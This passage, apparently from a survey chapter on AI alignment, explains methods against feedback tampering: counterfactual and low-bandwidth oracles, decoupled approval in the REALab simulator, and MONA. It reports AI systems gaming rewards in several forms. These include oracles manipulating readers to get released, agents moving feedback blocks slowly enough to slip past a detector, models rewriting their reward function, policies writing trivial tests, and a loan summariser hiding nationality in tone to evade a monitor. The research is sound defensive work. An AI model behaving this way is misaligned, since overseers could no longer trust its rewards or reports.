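The remedy, which resembles the filtered decision process of Oh and colleagues, is to treat the person's habit as part of the environment. Recommending an action then has that action's effects with probability θ and the habit's effects otherwise, so an ordinary planning method can find the best advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this advice never does worse than the habit alone, if the designer knows both θ and the habit. In the example, the best advice is the old treatment unless θ is above 0.95.

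In a simulated machine-repair problem where the person's habit is never to repair anything, advice that ignored how often the person would follow it lost up to 13.3% of the achievable return. It lost nothing when the adherence rate θ was above 0.88. Deviating from the advice can also improve the return if the person's habit is better than the advice in some situations.

Another solution is to package recommendations that depend on each other. *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups each preparatory step with the later steps that make it worthwhile, so that a person adopts all of them or none. The new treatment and its follow-up would form one such group.

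A fixed θ is a simplification. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) lets the probability of each action depend on both the advice and the situation. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), this probability also depends on earlier advice, because frequent recommendations can tire a patient. The policy must then balance the benefit of today's recommendation against its effect on whether the patient follows the next one.

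### Cooling two buildings

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane described live trials of a system that used many of these ideas. The trials took place at a university and at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the policy recommended 12 settings for the cooling plant, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used.

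A rule-based controller ran each plant by default. The policy's recommendations took effect only after an operator flipped a switch, and the building's system checked each action and could change it. The rule-based controller took over again if the policy broke a limit by more than a tolerated margin or found no permitted action. Either side could also stop the policy by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch to restart it.

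The team began with less than a year of logs from the old controller. That controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings hardly ever varied, and the logs failed the overlap condition. The first models predicted energy use well from the sensor readings but made no use of the actions, so they could not help choose between actions. An ordinary test on held-out logs would not have revealed this.

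The engineers therefore wrote tests based on what they knew about cooling. For example, running too many chillers when demand is low should raise the predicted energy use. The combined score on these tests became the main criterion for releasing a new model. Choosing the model's inputs more carefully helped, but the model still failed to learn the effect of some pumps that used a lot of power. The team eventually trained only on data from periods when the new policy was in control, even though the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

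To collect this data cautiously, the policy used ten neural networks and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. It first discarded settings that might break a limit, leaving a wider margin where the networks disagreed. In 95% of decisions, it then chose the setting with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and a penalty for disagreement. In the other 5%, about 14 decisions a day, disagreement counted in a setting's favour, so the policy tried promising settings it was unsure about. The team retrained the model daily, far more often than a careful human review of each round would allow.

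Specifying the 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings was also difficult. Building managers could easily recognise a violation but had never had to list every limit in advance. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, and others ruled out settings that the old controller used.

Each trial lasted three months, with the policy and the old controller used on alternate days. After adjusting for temperature and demand, the policy used about 9% less energy than the old controller at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex. It kept sensor readings within their limits about as often. The savings grew over time, possibly because the model had more data, but software fixes and cooler weather could also explain this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classifies the work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The trials were too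 short to test parts of the system separately, so it is unknown how much pessimism or exploration contributed to the savings.

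## Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

A policy that only gives advice still affects the world when somebody acts on it. Suppose a bank asks an AI system what percentage of its customers will withdraw their savings next month. Without a forecast, the figure will be 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Publishing a forecast of 5% changes nothing, but publishing 100% causes a panic in which everyone withdraws. Both forecasts are *self-confirming*, meaning they come true once people know them.

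Now suppose the trainer rewards published forecasts for accuracy, with a reward of −(F − o)², where F is the actual percentage and o is the forecast. A forecast of 5 receives −4 on average because withdrawals vary. A forecast of 100 receives 0, the highest possible reward, so training favours the forecast that causes the bank run. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that standard accuracy scores are higher when the outcome is easier to predict, so they reward a forecaster for making the world more predictable.

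### Erasing some of the answers

An *oracle*, in AI safety research, is a system that can do nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about it. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release would bring the highest reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer would remove the incentive to manipulate readers, but accurate answers would then earn nothing either. Their *counterfactual oracle* solves this with occasional erasures:

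1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity F, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random draw that the oracle can neither predict nor influence determines whether to erase the answer.
3. Usually there is no erasure. The oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
4. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and pays a reward for accuracy.

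The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure E happens and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a score that is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. The bank's −(F − o)² is one example.

The expected reward for an answer o is P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]. The probability of erasure, P(E), is positive and the same for every answer, so it does not affect which answer is best. The other factor covers only cases in which nobody reads o, so o cannot influence F. The best answer is therefore E[F | E], the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer.

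If the bank erases 1% of forecasts, a forecast of 5 has an expected reward of 0.01 × (−4) = −0.04, and a forecast of 100 has one of 0.01 × (−4 − 95²) = −90.29. If it erases half of them, the expected rewards are −2 and −4,514.5, so the forecast of 5 scores higher in both cases.

Releasing an answer to readers corresponds to carrying out a proposed action. The earlier arrangements trained mostly on actions that were carried out, but this one trains only on answers that the executor withheld.

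### When publication changes the outcome

In the bank example, publishing the right forecast changed nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a harder case by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people do see it, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and people see a prediction of 6, it earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

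The network learned to predict what would happen without publication, so its error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. The profit rule implies that the average squared error on published predictions should settle at about 19.

The self-confirming prediction for this company is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. It is accurate after publication, but it depends on both the company and how investors react. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, argues that the counterfactual answer is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on how people react to it. He also shows that the design works without a reward function. A system that predicts the next observation in a sequence can receive an "erasure" signal and predict what follows it. Comparing its predictions with and without the signal shows how far publication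 could change the outcome, here from 6 to 10.5.

### Questions that require somebody to act

The automated grader limits what people can ask. "Will this treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if doctors test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. If the hospital erases one answer in 50, it has to run a trial for one question in 50 without seeing the forecast. A research team could ask for the report it would write after a year of work, but after an erasure it would have to do that work so that the grader had a report to compare with the answer.

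Users must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased. If they do ask, the first oracle's best answer describes a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

The answer can be long, and one erasure can cover several questions if the reward adds up their scores. An oracle can also name the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability, and Armstrong and O'Rourke choose a score that favours naming that outcome. With one such score, an oracle that honestly reports a probability of p earns p² on average, so naming an outcome with a probability of 0.5 earns 0.25, while naming one with a probability of 0.3 earns 0.09.

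### Answers from a short list

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, people read every answer and the trainer rewards every answer, but the oracle must choose from a short list that the designers believe is safe. In the extreme case, it can only say yes or no. If the oracle must pick which of n companies' shares will perform best next week, its reward could be (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the chosen company's rank, so the best pick earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

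An oracle that must choose from a short list of answers is unlikely to persuade someone to release it, but its predictions can still be self-confirming. For example, investors may bid up the share that it names. If the bank's list contained only 5% and 100%, training would still favour the bank run. The design suits questions whose best answer does not depend on whether the oracle gives one.

Its advantage is that it can handle questions whose answers depend on people acting. To find a promising research project, a funder could pay for the oracle's pick and a project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick did. "Better" can be judged entirely subjectively, which would be hard to do with a counterfactual oracle's automated grader.

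Combining several short answers into a longer one brings back the danger. Suppose designers trust any five-bit message, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could get five bits from each of two oracles. But if nobody can check the first half before running the second oracle, the two halves could form a harmful message, even though each is safe on its own.

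### A person who judges one decision in 100,000

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied a similar idea to supervision. In his *Human in counterfactual loop*, a machine that needs a verdict on a decision has a small chance, say 0.001%, of consulting a person. If consulted, the person receives the context and gives a verdict, possibly long after the decision. Whether or not it consults the person, the machine acts on its prediction of what the person would say.

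The predicted verdict thus serves as the executor, and the real verdicts only train the predictor. A fleet of machines that makes 10 million decisions a day would need about 100 real verdicts a day, so a reviewer or panel could spend far longer on each one than live supervision allows. Christiano argues that with a good predictor, every failure is either a prediction error or a mistake that the person would have made too. A weak predictor needs to consult the person more often. Designers could test whether the predictor is ready by checking whether it predicts the verdict of long deliberation better than a person making quick decisions does.

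This sampling addresses a weakness of the fixed blocker in *Trial without Error*, which learned from old frames while the policy reached new situations. Here, the labels keep coming from current decisions, so any error that the policy exploits often soon appears in the sample. But the sample misses most rare errors. If the fleet makes a serious mistake once in a million decisions, it makes ten a day, and the sample includes one only about every 27 years.

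### Ordinary training with randomly chosen cases

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) argues that erasing answers is close to ordinary supervised learning, which trains a system on examples with known correct answers, called labels. An erasure selects the current case as a training example. The label is what then happens in the world, and the loss is the distance between the label and the stored answer.

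Unlike common practice, this method requires the label to be independent of the oracle's answer, so a person who produces the label may see the question but not the answer. It also requires the random selection to come after the oracle has answered, and training to continue for as long as the oracle is in use.

Developers often train a system on old examples and then release it, though it may meet different cases in use. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends labelling a random sample of live cases instead. A system that cannot predict which cases will be labelled cannot behave well only on those cases. By contrast, the language model in *Training Natural Schemers* could find out when it was being monitored. Christiano adds that precautions that take less work are usually enough.

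### Tampering with the grader

In the comments on Wei Dai's essay, the researcher Alex Turner objected that the grader is a physical machine, so an oracle could improve its score by interfering with it. Designers would then be relying on secure containment of a system that is trying to escape. Wei Dai replied that comparing a stored answer with an independent label leaves much less room for interference than letting a person judge the answer.

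Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not reinforce tampering. It adjusts the system to reduce the calculated loss, so an oracle that forced its recorded loss to zero would stop the adjustments. The remaining danger is that training happens to produce a system with the wrong aim, which researchers call a failure of *inner alignment*.

Wei Dai accepted this and found the problem harder than it first seemed. A system that aims for a low recorded loss and one that aims for a small true distance from the label behave identically until one of them has a chance to tamper. Even the second system could reduce the distance by changing the label. A safe system would answer as if it had no influence on the label, even when it did. Wei Dai called such a system a rather unnatural kind of agent.

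Late labels are also risky because the oracle may predict that a hostile government or AI system will control its training signal by the time they arrive. The best-scoring answer may then be one that serves the hostile party.

### Caring about later questions

The design also assumes that the oracle chooses each answer only for its reward on the current question. An oracle that valued later rewards could use a published answer, which earns no reward, to make future questions easier.

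A commenter called Ofer described a training method that would produce such an oracle. The method replaces the system's parameters with random ones after each failure and leaves them alone after each success. Suppose one system succeeds 90% of the time, and another succeeds 99% of the time because its answers make later questions easier. On average, the method keeps the first system for 10 questions and the second, manipulative one for 100.

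Ofer later agreed that this argument does not apply to gradient descent, which follows the loss on the current question, but thought it still applied to evolutionary methods. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, evolution strategies showed a similar tendency and found whatever raised total reward. Christiano said most algorithms in use are known to optimise reward within each episode, at least roughly.

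The researcher Evan Hubinger was less reassured, because systems that look beyond the current episode may be simpler or easier for training to find, especially when one episode can affect the next. Wei Dai replied that there is no reason for an oracle that gives a single answer to learn to plan ahead, and that gradient descent should keep reducing how far ahead it looks. Both arguments are theoretical. Wei Dai ended by recommending work on inner alignment in general rather than trying to block each failure separately.

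### Zeros and early mistakes

Giving a reward of zero for every published answer is harmless if the oracle already has an accurate model of the rules, but it can slow down a system that has to learn them. Suppose a good answer scores 1, a poor one scores 0.5, and 1% of answers are erased before anyone reads them. With the zeros included, the average rewards are 0.01 and 0.005. The random choice of which answers to erase adds so much noise that the trainer would need roughly 2,000 trials of each answer to tell them apart reliably. If the trainer skips the update whenever people read the answer, it needs only one erasure of each, which takes about 100 trials per answer.

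Giving published answers a reward of 0 causes more trouble with a score such as −(F − o)², because 0 is then the highest possible reward and every published answer is scored as if it were perfect. Skipping the update for published answers avoids this, much as Conrad and colleagues left overridden steps out of their drone's policy update. Armstrong and O'Rourke's network also learned only when its answer was erased.

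Exploration by an untrained oracle is also risky, because people read most of its attempts. At an erasure rate of 1%, collecting 10,000 training examples means publishing 990,000 answers, and one of them might be harmful by chance. Random text is very unlikely to persuade anyone, and the reward doesn't push the oracle towards persuasion. The risk is higher if the oracle starts as a language model, because its first attempts are already fluent. Designers can avoid most of the risk by erasing every answer until the oracle is accurate, and only then releasing some.

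### Two oracles with separate coins

Erasing one oracle's answer does not remove the influence of another's. Suppose two firms run identical counterfactual oracles, each with its own 1% erasure rate, and both predict the profit of the company that would earn 6. When the first firm erases its prediction, investors still see the second firm's prediction 99% of the time. If both oracles settle on a prediction p, then

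p = 0.99 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6p) + 0.01 × 6

which gives p ≈ 10.4. This is almost the self-confirming prediction of 10.5, even though each firm has followed the rules. If the two firms share one random draw and erase their predictions together, the answer returns to 6. This requires coordination between everyone whose oracle might affect the same outcome.

### Forecasts for people who will read them

Even a single, well-behaved counterfactual oracle describes a world in which its user never reads the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this is the wrong world, since people consult an oracle to act on what they learn. On this view, influence is acceptable, and the danger is letting the system choose among several self-confirming answers. In one example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Answers of 10% and 90% would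 both come true, because the first would discourage investors and the second would attract them.

Heitzig's oracle uses a fixed rule to determine the set of values it reports. If readers respond to higher forecasts by raising the outcome, the set is the interval from the outcome with no forecast to the value that repeated forecasts would approach. For the company that would earn 6 with no forecast, repeated forecasts would be 7.8, then 8.88, and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report the interval from 6 to 10.5. The oracle has no choice of answer to exploit, but the user gets a less precise answer.

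Hudson instead asks for a separate forecast for each action the user might take. Each forecast assumes a particular action, so it can't change the outcome it predicts by changing what the user does. But the forecaster can still lie to influence which action the user chooses. Suppose action 1 has a 50% chance of success and action 2 has a 25% chance. A common way to score the forecaster is by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, the user chooses action 1 and the forecaster scores −0.69 on average. If it claims that action 1 has only a 20% chance, the user chooses action 2, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the forecaster scores −0.56 on average.

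Hudson's remedy is to use two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the other's. Steering the user towards a more predictable action then raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster benefits. If one forecaster lies about action 1 and the other is honest, a user who believes the more favourable forecast still chooses action 1, and the liar loses about 0.22. The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments used a toy environment.

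A forecaster could also answer as if someone would delete its output, even if no output is ever deleted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking questions this way of "Scientist AI", a proposed system that predicts without pursuing goals. It warns that if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, any probability might count as correct. Actually deleting some outputs avoids this problem because the situation then sometimes occurs and leaves a record. Christiano gives much the same reason for occasionally consulting a real person.

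In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training the Scientist AI on a fixed dataset and never rewarding it for the effects of its answers. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any one level of training loss before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be small because nothing in the training signal favours such errors. They acknowledge that their formal condition on training is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. Hudson notes that a predictor trained only on historical data might still learn to steer outcomes once its predictions can affect them.

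In this scheme, the results of published answers may enter a later training dataset as ordinary observations. The next predictor would then learn from events that the previous one had influenced. The designers would still have to withhold some answers to get records free of that influence.

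## Approval of actions that are not carried out

Withholding answers works for an oracle, but a robot or a personal assistant is useful only if it acts. Its actions may affect whatever produces its feedback. One remedy is to let the policy act but train it on ratings of other actions, which need not be carried out.

### When an action changes its own rating

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes an automated assistant that learns from its user's reported satisfaction. The assistant could raise its ratings by being more useful, or by getting the user hooked on games, which would make the user's wishes easier to predict and satisfy. The second method is tampering, because it changes the process that produces the feedback instead of doing the task.

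The ordinary MDP cannot represent this problem because it assumes that the correct reward always reaches the trainer. Kumar and colleagues therefore define a *corrupt-feedback MDP*, which adds a set of possible queries, a set of possible answers and a corruption function c. The system's designers separately choose a feedback function δ(s, k), which gives the supervisor's answer to query k in state s. The corruption function determines what the trainer receives, based on that answer and on s′, the state that follows the executed action. The true reward is still part of the model and measures how well the policy does the task, but the trainer may never receive it.

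A query can be a request for *approval*, a rating of how good an action looks, including its likely later effects. Because the rating already covers those effects, the trainer doesn't need to add up later ratings and can favour the action with the highest rating now, which is the same as using a discount factor of 0. Christiano proposed training systems this way in 2014 and called them *approval-directed agents*.

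Approval alone does not prevent tampering. Suppose an assistant can either work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to all feedback at that step. If the trainer collects feedback on each action as the assistant carries it out, working scores 1 and pressing the button scores 0 + 10 = 10. Training then reinforces pressing the button, although the supervisor does not approve of it.

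Language models have also tampered with their rewards. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In less than 1% of cases, the models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which they had not been trained to do. Further training against gaming did not eliminate this behavior. According to the review, such a sequence of tasks may not arise naturally.

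### Two draws from one policy

The most direct solution is for a person to rate each proposal before it takes effect. Pressing the button then scores 0, because nobody has pressed it yet. However, the system has to wait for a person at every step. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, remove the wait with the following procedure:

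1. The policy observes the state s.
2. It draws two actions independently from the same probabilities π(· | s): an action a to carry out and an action k to ask about.
3. Action a takes effect and leads to the next state s′. The supervisor rates k, and the trainer receives d = δ(s, k) + c(s′), where c(s′) is the corruption.
4. The trainer updates the policy's parameters θ with step size α:

θ ← θ + α d ∇ log π(k | s)

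The term ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of k. The executed action does not appear in the update. If k always equaled a, this would be an ordinary policy-gradient method.

Suppose the assistant presses the button 30% of the time. The corruption adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, whatever the trainer asks about. Queries about work return an average of 1 + 3 = 4 and queries about the button return an average of 0 + 3 = 3, so the true gap of 1 remains.

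The general proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the query concerns. Leaving out the step size, the average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The corruption separates into its own product because s′ depends on a, and the policy drew a and k independently. The last factor is zero:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

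The sums run over all actions k, and the last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Only the first term remains, which is the average update that uncorrupted approval would give.

The push on each action's score in the example is calculated as it was for the delivery robot. The overall average feedback is 3.7 with or without decoupling. Ordinary training pushes the score for work by 0.7 × (1 − 3.7) = −1.89, while decoupled approval pushes it by 0.7 × (4 − 3.7) = +0.21, the same amount as uncorrupted approval would.

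The corruption still adds noise, because the feedback on any query rises by 10 whenever the assistant presses the button. The trainer therefore needs about 170 queries about each action before the gap of 1 is twice its standard error. The noise shrinks as the policy learns to press the button less often.

Decoupling also suits a system with an executor, because the update doesn't use the executed action and so an override cannot distort the record of the step. A supervisor can rate the delivery robot's playground shortcut as bad even if the executor blocks it every time, so the trainer can learn about the shortcut without the executor ever letting it through by mistake. Counterfactual oracles use a similar separation, since they are rewarded only for answers that people don't read.

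### A trap for Q-learning

With Q-learning, drawing the two actions independently at each step is not enough. Suppose the button's estimated value is currently higher than that of work. The assistant then mostly presses the button and mostly asks about it, so the button's estimated value stays near 10. The rare queries about work usually return 11, because the assistant is usually pressing the button when it makes them, so the estimated value of work slowly rises.

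Once the value of work exceeds the button's, the policy switches to work and the bonus disappears. The trainer then queries work at almost every step and receives 1, so the value of work soon drops below the button's again. The button is therefore the preferred action most of the time. The two draws are independent given the current policy, but both change when the policy changes, so queries about the button tend to occur when the assistant is pressing it.

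Uesato and colleagues correct this by dividing the step size by the probability of the query, which gives rare queries more weight. They prove that the differences between the learned values then converge to the true differences in approval. They ran this two-action problem 100 times with random starting values. The corrected method preferred work on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs, the uncorrected one in 15, and Q-learning without decoupling in none.

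### Feedback stored in movable blocks

In REALab, a 3D simulator built at DeepMind, the simulated agent can physically tamper with its feedback. The simulator stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push or throw like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next value, and moving the other corrupts every later value.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the value read from the blocks ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards and did not penalise tampering.

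| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector as penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Plain approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Plain approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

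Decoupled policy gradients matched the rate in the last row, which is for an agent that gains nothing from moving the blocks. The detector probably did not make tampering worse, since results for ordinary RL varied by 20 percentage points between runs. But it did not reduce tampering either, even though it had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent before training began. Like the blocker in Road Runner, it failed against a policy that trained against it. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

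Most of the improvement over ordinary RL came with the switch to plain approval, before decoupling was added. The plain-approval agents tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but they had no incentive to seek one out because training rewarded them only for the current step. They also had an approver that already knew the task, which the ordinary RL agents lacked.

In a second task, where the approver did mark down tampering, plain and decoupled policy gradients both tampered in 1% of episodes. Decoupling therefore seems to matter most when the supervisor doesn't recognise tampering and the opportunity to tamper lies on the route to the goal. On 1,000 small, randomly generated problems with large corruptions, decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80% of the approver's return on every problem, while plain approval did so on 35%.

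These experiments date from 2020 and needed about 100 million steps of simulated approval, far more than people could supply.

### Corruption that favours one answer

The cancellation fails if tampering raises the rating of one action more than the others. Suppose the assistant, instead of pressing a button, persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good. This adds 10 to the rating of "persuade" and nothing to the rating of "work".

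If the assistant persuades with probability p, queries about persuasion return 10p on average, while queries about work return 1. Persuasion therefore has the higher average return when p is above 0.1. When p is below 0.1, training makes persuasion even rarer. Uesato and colleagues therefore suspect that a weaker guarantee holds if such actions are rare enough to begin with. But if the supervisor stays persuaded, the guarantee could fail after a single success.

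Decoupling also requires a supervisor who can foresee consequences. The proof shows that the policy moves towards higher approval, but this helps only if the action with the highest approval is also the best in the long run. Decoupled queries make foresight harder, because the supervisor has to rate an action without ever observing its results.

Uesato and colleagues suggest asking about larger actions, such as where a robot should go rather than how it should move each motor. People can judge larger actions more easily, but these actions also leave more room for tampering, since a single instruction may start a long series of movements.

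### Leaving the planning to the approver

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address tampering that takes several steps to set up. They define a *multi-step reward hack* as an unwanted strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps to do so. The supervisor may be unable to recognise such a strategy, especially if the policy is more capable than the supervisor.

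MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the reward that training expects from the next state onwards. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what happens later.

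*MONA*, an essay by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the same method, distinguishes between foresight from optimisation and foresight from reward. In ordinary training, a plan succeeds if it leads to reward, whether or not anybody understands why. With MONA, the reward for setting up a plan is only what the overseer expects it to be worth. In code, the main change is to split each episode into single steps before the policy update, so a reward at step two no longer affects the update for the action at step one.

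MONA and decoupled approval guard against different forms of tampering. Suppose the assistant can loosen a wire today, which earns an approval of 0 but adds 10 to every rating tomorrow. Working on both days earns 2, while loosening the wire and then working earns 0 + 11 = 11, so ordinary training favours loosening the wire. MONA compares only today's ratings, 1 for working and 0 for loosening the wire, so it favours working. Decoupled approval also favours working, because it too considers one step at a time.

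Pressing the button gives a different result because it raises the rating of that same step. MONA rates the action that the policy carries out. If the rating arrives after the press, the button scores 10 and MONA favours it, whereas decoupled approval still favours work. However, MONA doesn't need later corruption to affect all queries equally. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA policy has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later rewards.

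### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary policy had learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Because of a penalty of 0.002 per character, this scored slightly higher than the correct solution, which was eight characters longer. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate tests that the policy had not written.

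In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a policy that ignores nationality can earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

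Ordinary training produced a nearly perfect score, and the monitor rarely flagged a problem. The policy had learned to describe the same facts more negatively for English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, than for Welsh ones. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply lowered its score. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect that score.

The monitor probably did not cause the policy to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and ordinary training still produced the same hidden signal. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

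The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The policy should push one box into the hole, after which a camera ends the episode. If the policy first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both and get a reward of 2 instead of 1. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so pushing in the second box always increases the total reward.

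*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the released data. Ordinary PPO exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also removed the exploit from a policy that used it every time at the start of training, so it does more than keep the policy from discovering the exploit.

The approver in Camera Dropbox had an unusual advantage, because the researchers calculated its ratings from a policy that already did the task correctly. When they added noise to the ratings, fully short-sighted training solved the task less reliably. Training with a horizon of several steps restored performance, but with too long a horizon, the policy blocked the camera again. The safe horizon was longer when blocking the camera took more boxes. Designers who don't know which tricks are possible would have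 to guess how long a horizon is safe.

The programming result also depends partly on the approver. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, David Lindner, who worked on MONA, said the model that rated the tests probably scored broader ones somewhat higher, despite its instructions. If it had scored only correctness, trivial tests would have rated as well as thorough ones, and MONA would not have steered the policy away from them. Ordinary training with the same rater still produced trivial tests, so MONA also contributed to the result.

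### Approvers who foresee too much

Predicting the future accurately can make an approver less safe. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on loan decisions. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The policy soon learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which swayed the fixed copy. Training had rewarded the policy for influencing the copy's decision, though not for coordinating with its own later decision.

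Approval therefore must depend on how good an action seems to the overseer, not on what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. At the safe end, the overseer predicts whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. A less restrictive option is to predict how useful the action will be if the policy continues the task. At the other end, the overseer carries out the whole plan and uses the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

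A prediction market lies between these extremes. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders expected a high reward.

A human approver can make the same mistake. Filan raises an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo about an AI system writing a book. An approver reads the first paragraph, imagines a finished book that sells well, and rates the paragraph highly. The imagined book may be propaganda that the approver fails to recognise. In that case, training on single steps still rewards the start of a harmful plan.

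Filan concludes that MONA is safe if the approver does not foresee the high reward at all, or foresees both the reward and the harm behind it. The danger is that the approver foresees only the reward. For instance, a policy might hand a task to a company or a program that is known to meet its targets, so the approver can predict success but not the methods. Lindner accepts that such cases are possible but expects them to be uncommon, because the first steps of a reward hack usually look odd to people.

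Heath began to test approvers that have to learn how to judge actions. In Camera Dropbox, one classifier predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another whether it belonged to the camera trick. Approval was the difference between their outputs. The best run showed no reward hacking, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence of safety, because a policy that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. One of the classifiers was also trained on labelled examples of the trick, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody knows what the trick looks like.

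### What the policy can no longer learn

A MONA policy can do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the long-run value of an action when an expert takes over afterwards, a perfectly trained MONA policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. It can improve on the expert's choice at every step, whereas a policy trained to imitate the expert can only match it. If approval were based on the best possible policy, MONA would find that policy.

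MONA cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, but later considered it brilliant. An overseer who rated it as a mistake would have trained the program not to play it.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example exaggerates how much performance is lost by requiring approval. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and other surprising moves by Go programs make sense after people look about ten moves ahead. Filan suggests measuring the loss by training a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement as approval and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner is optimistic because people can often recognise a good research proposal they would not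 have thought of themselves.

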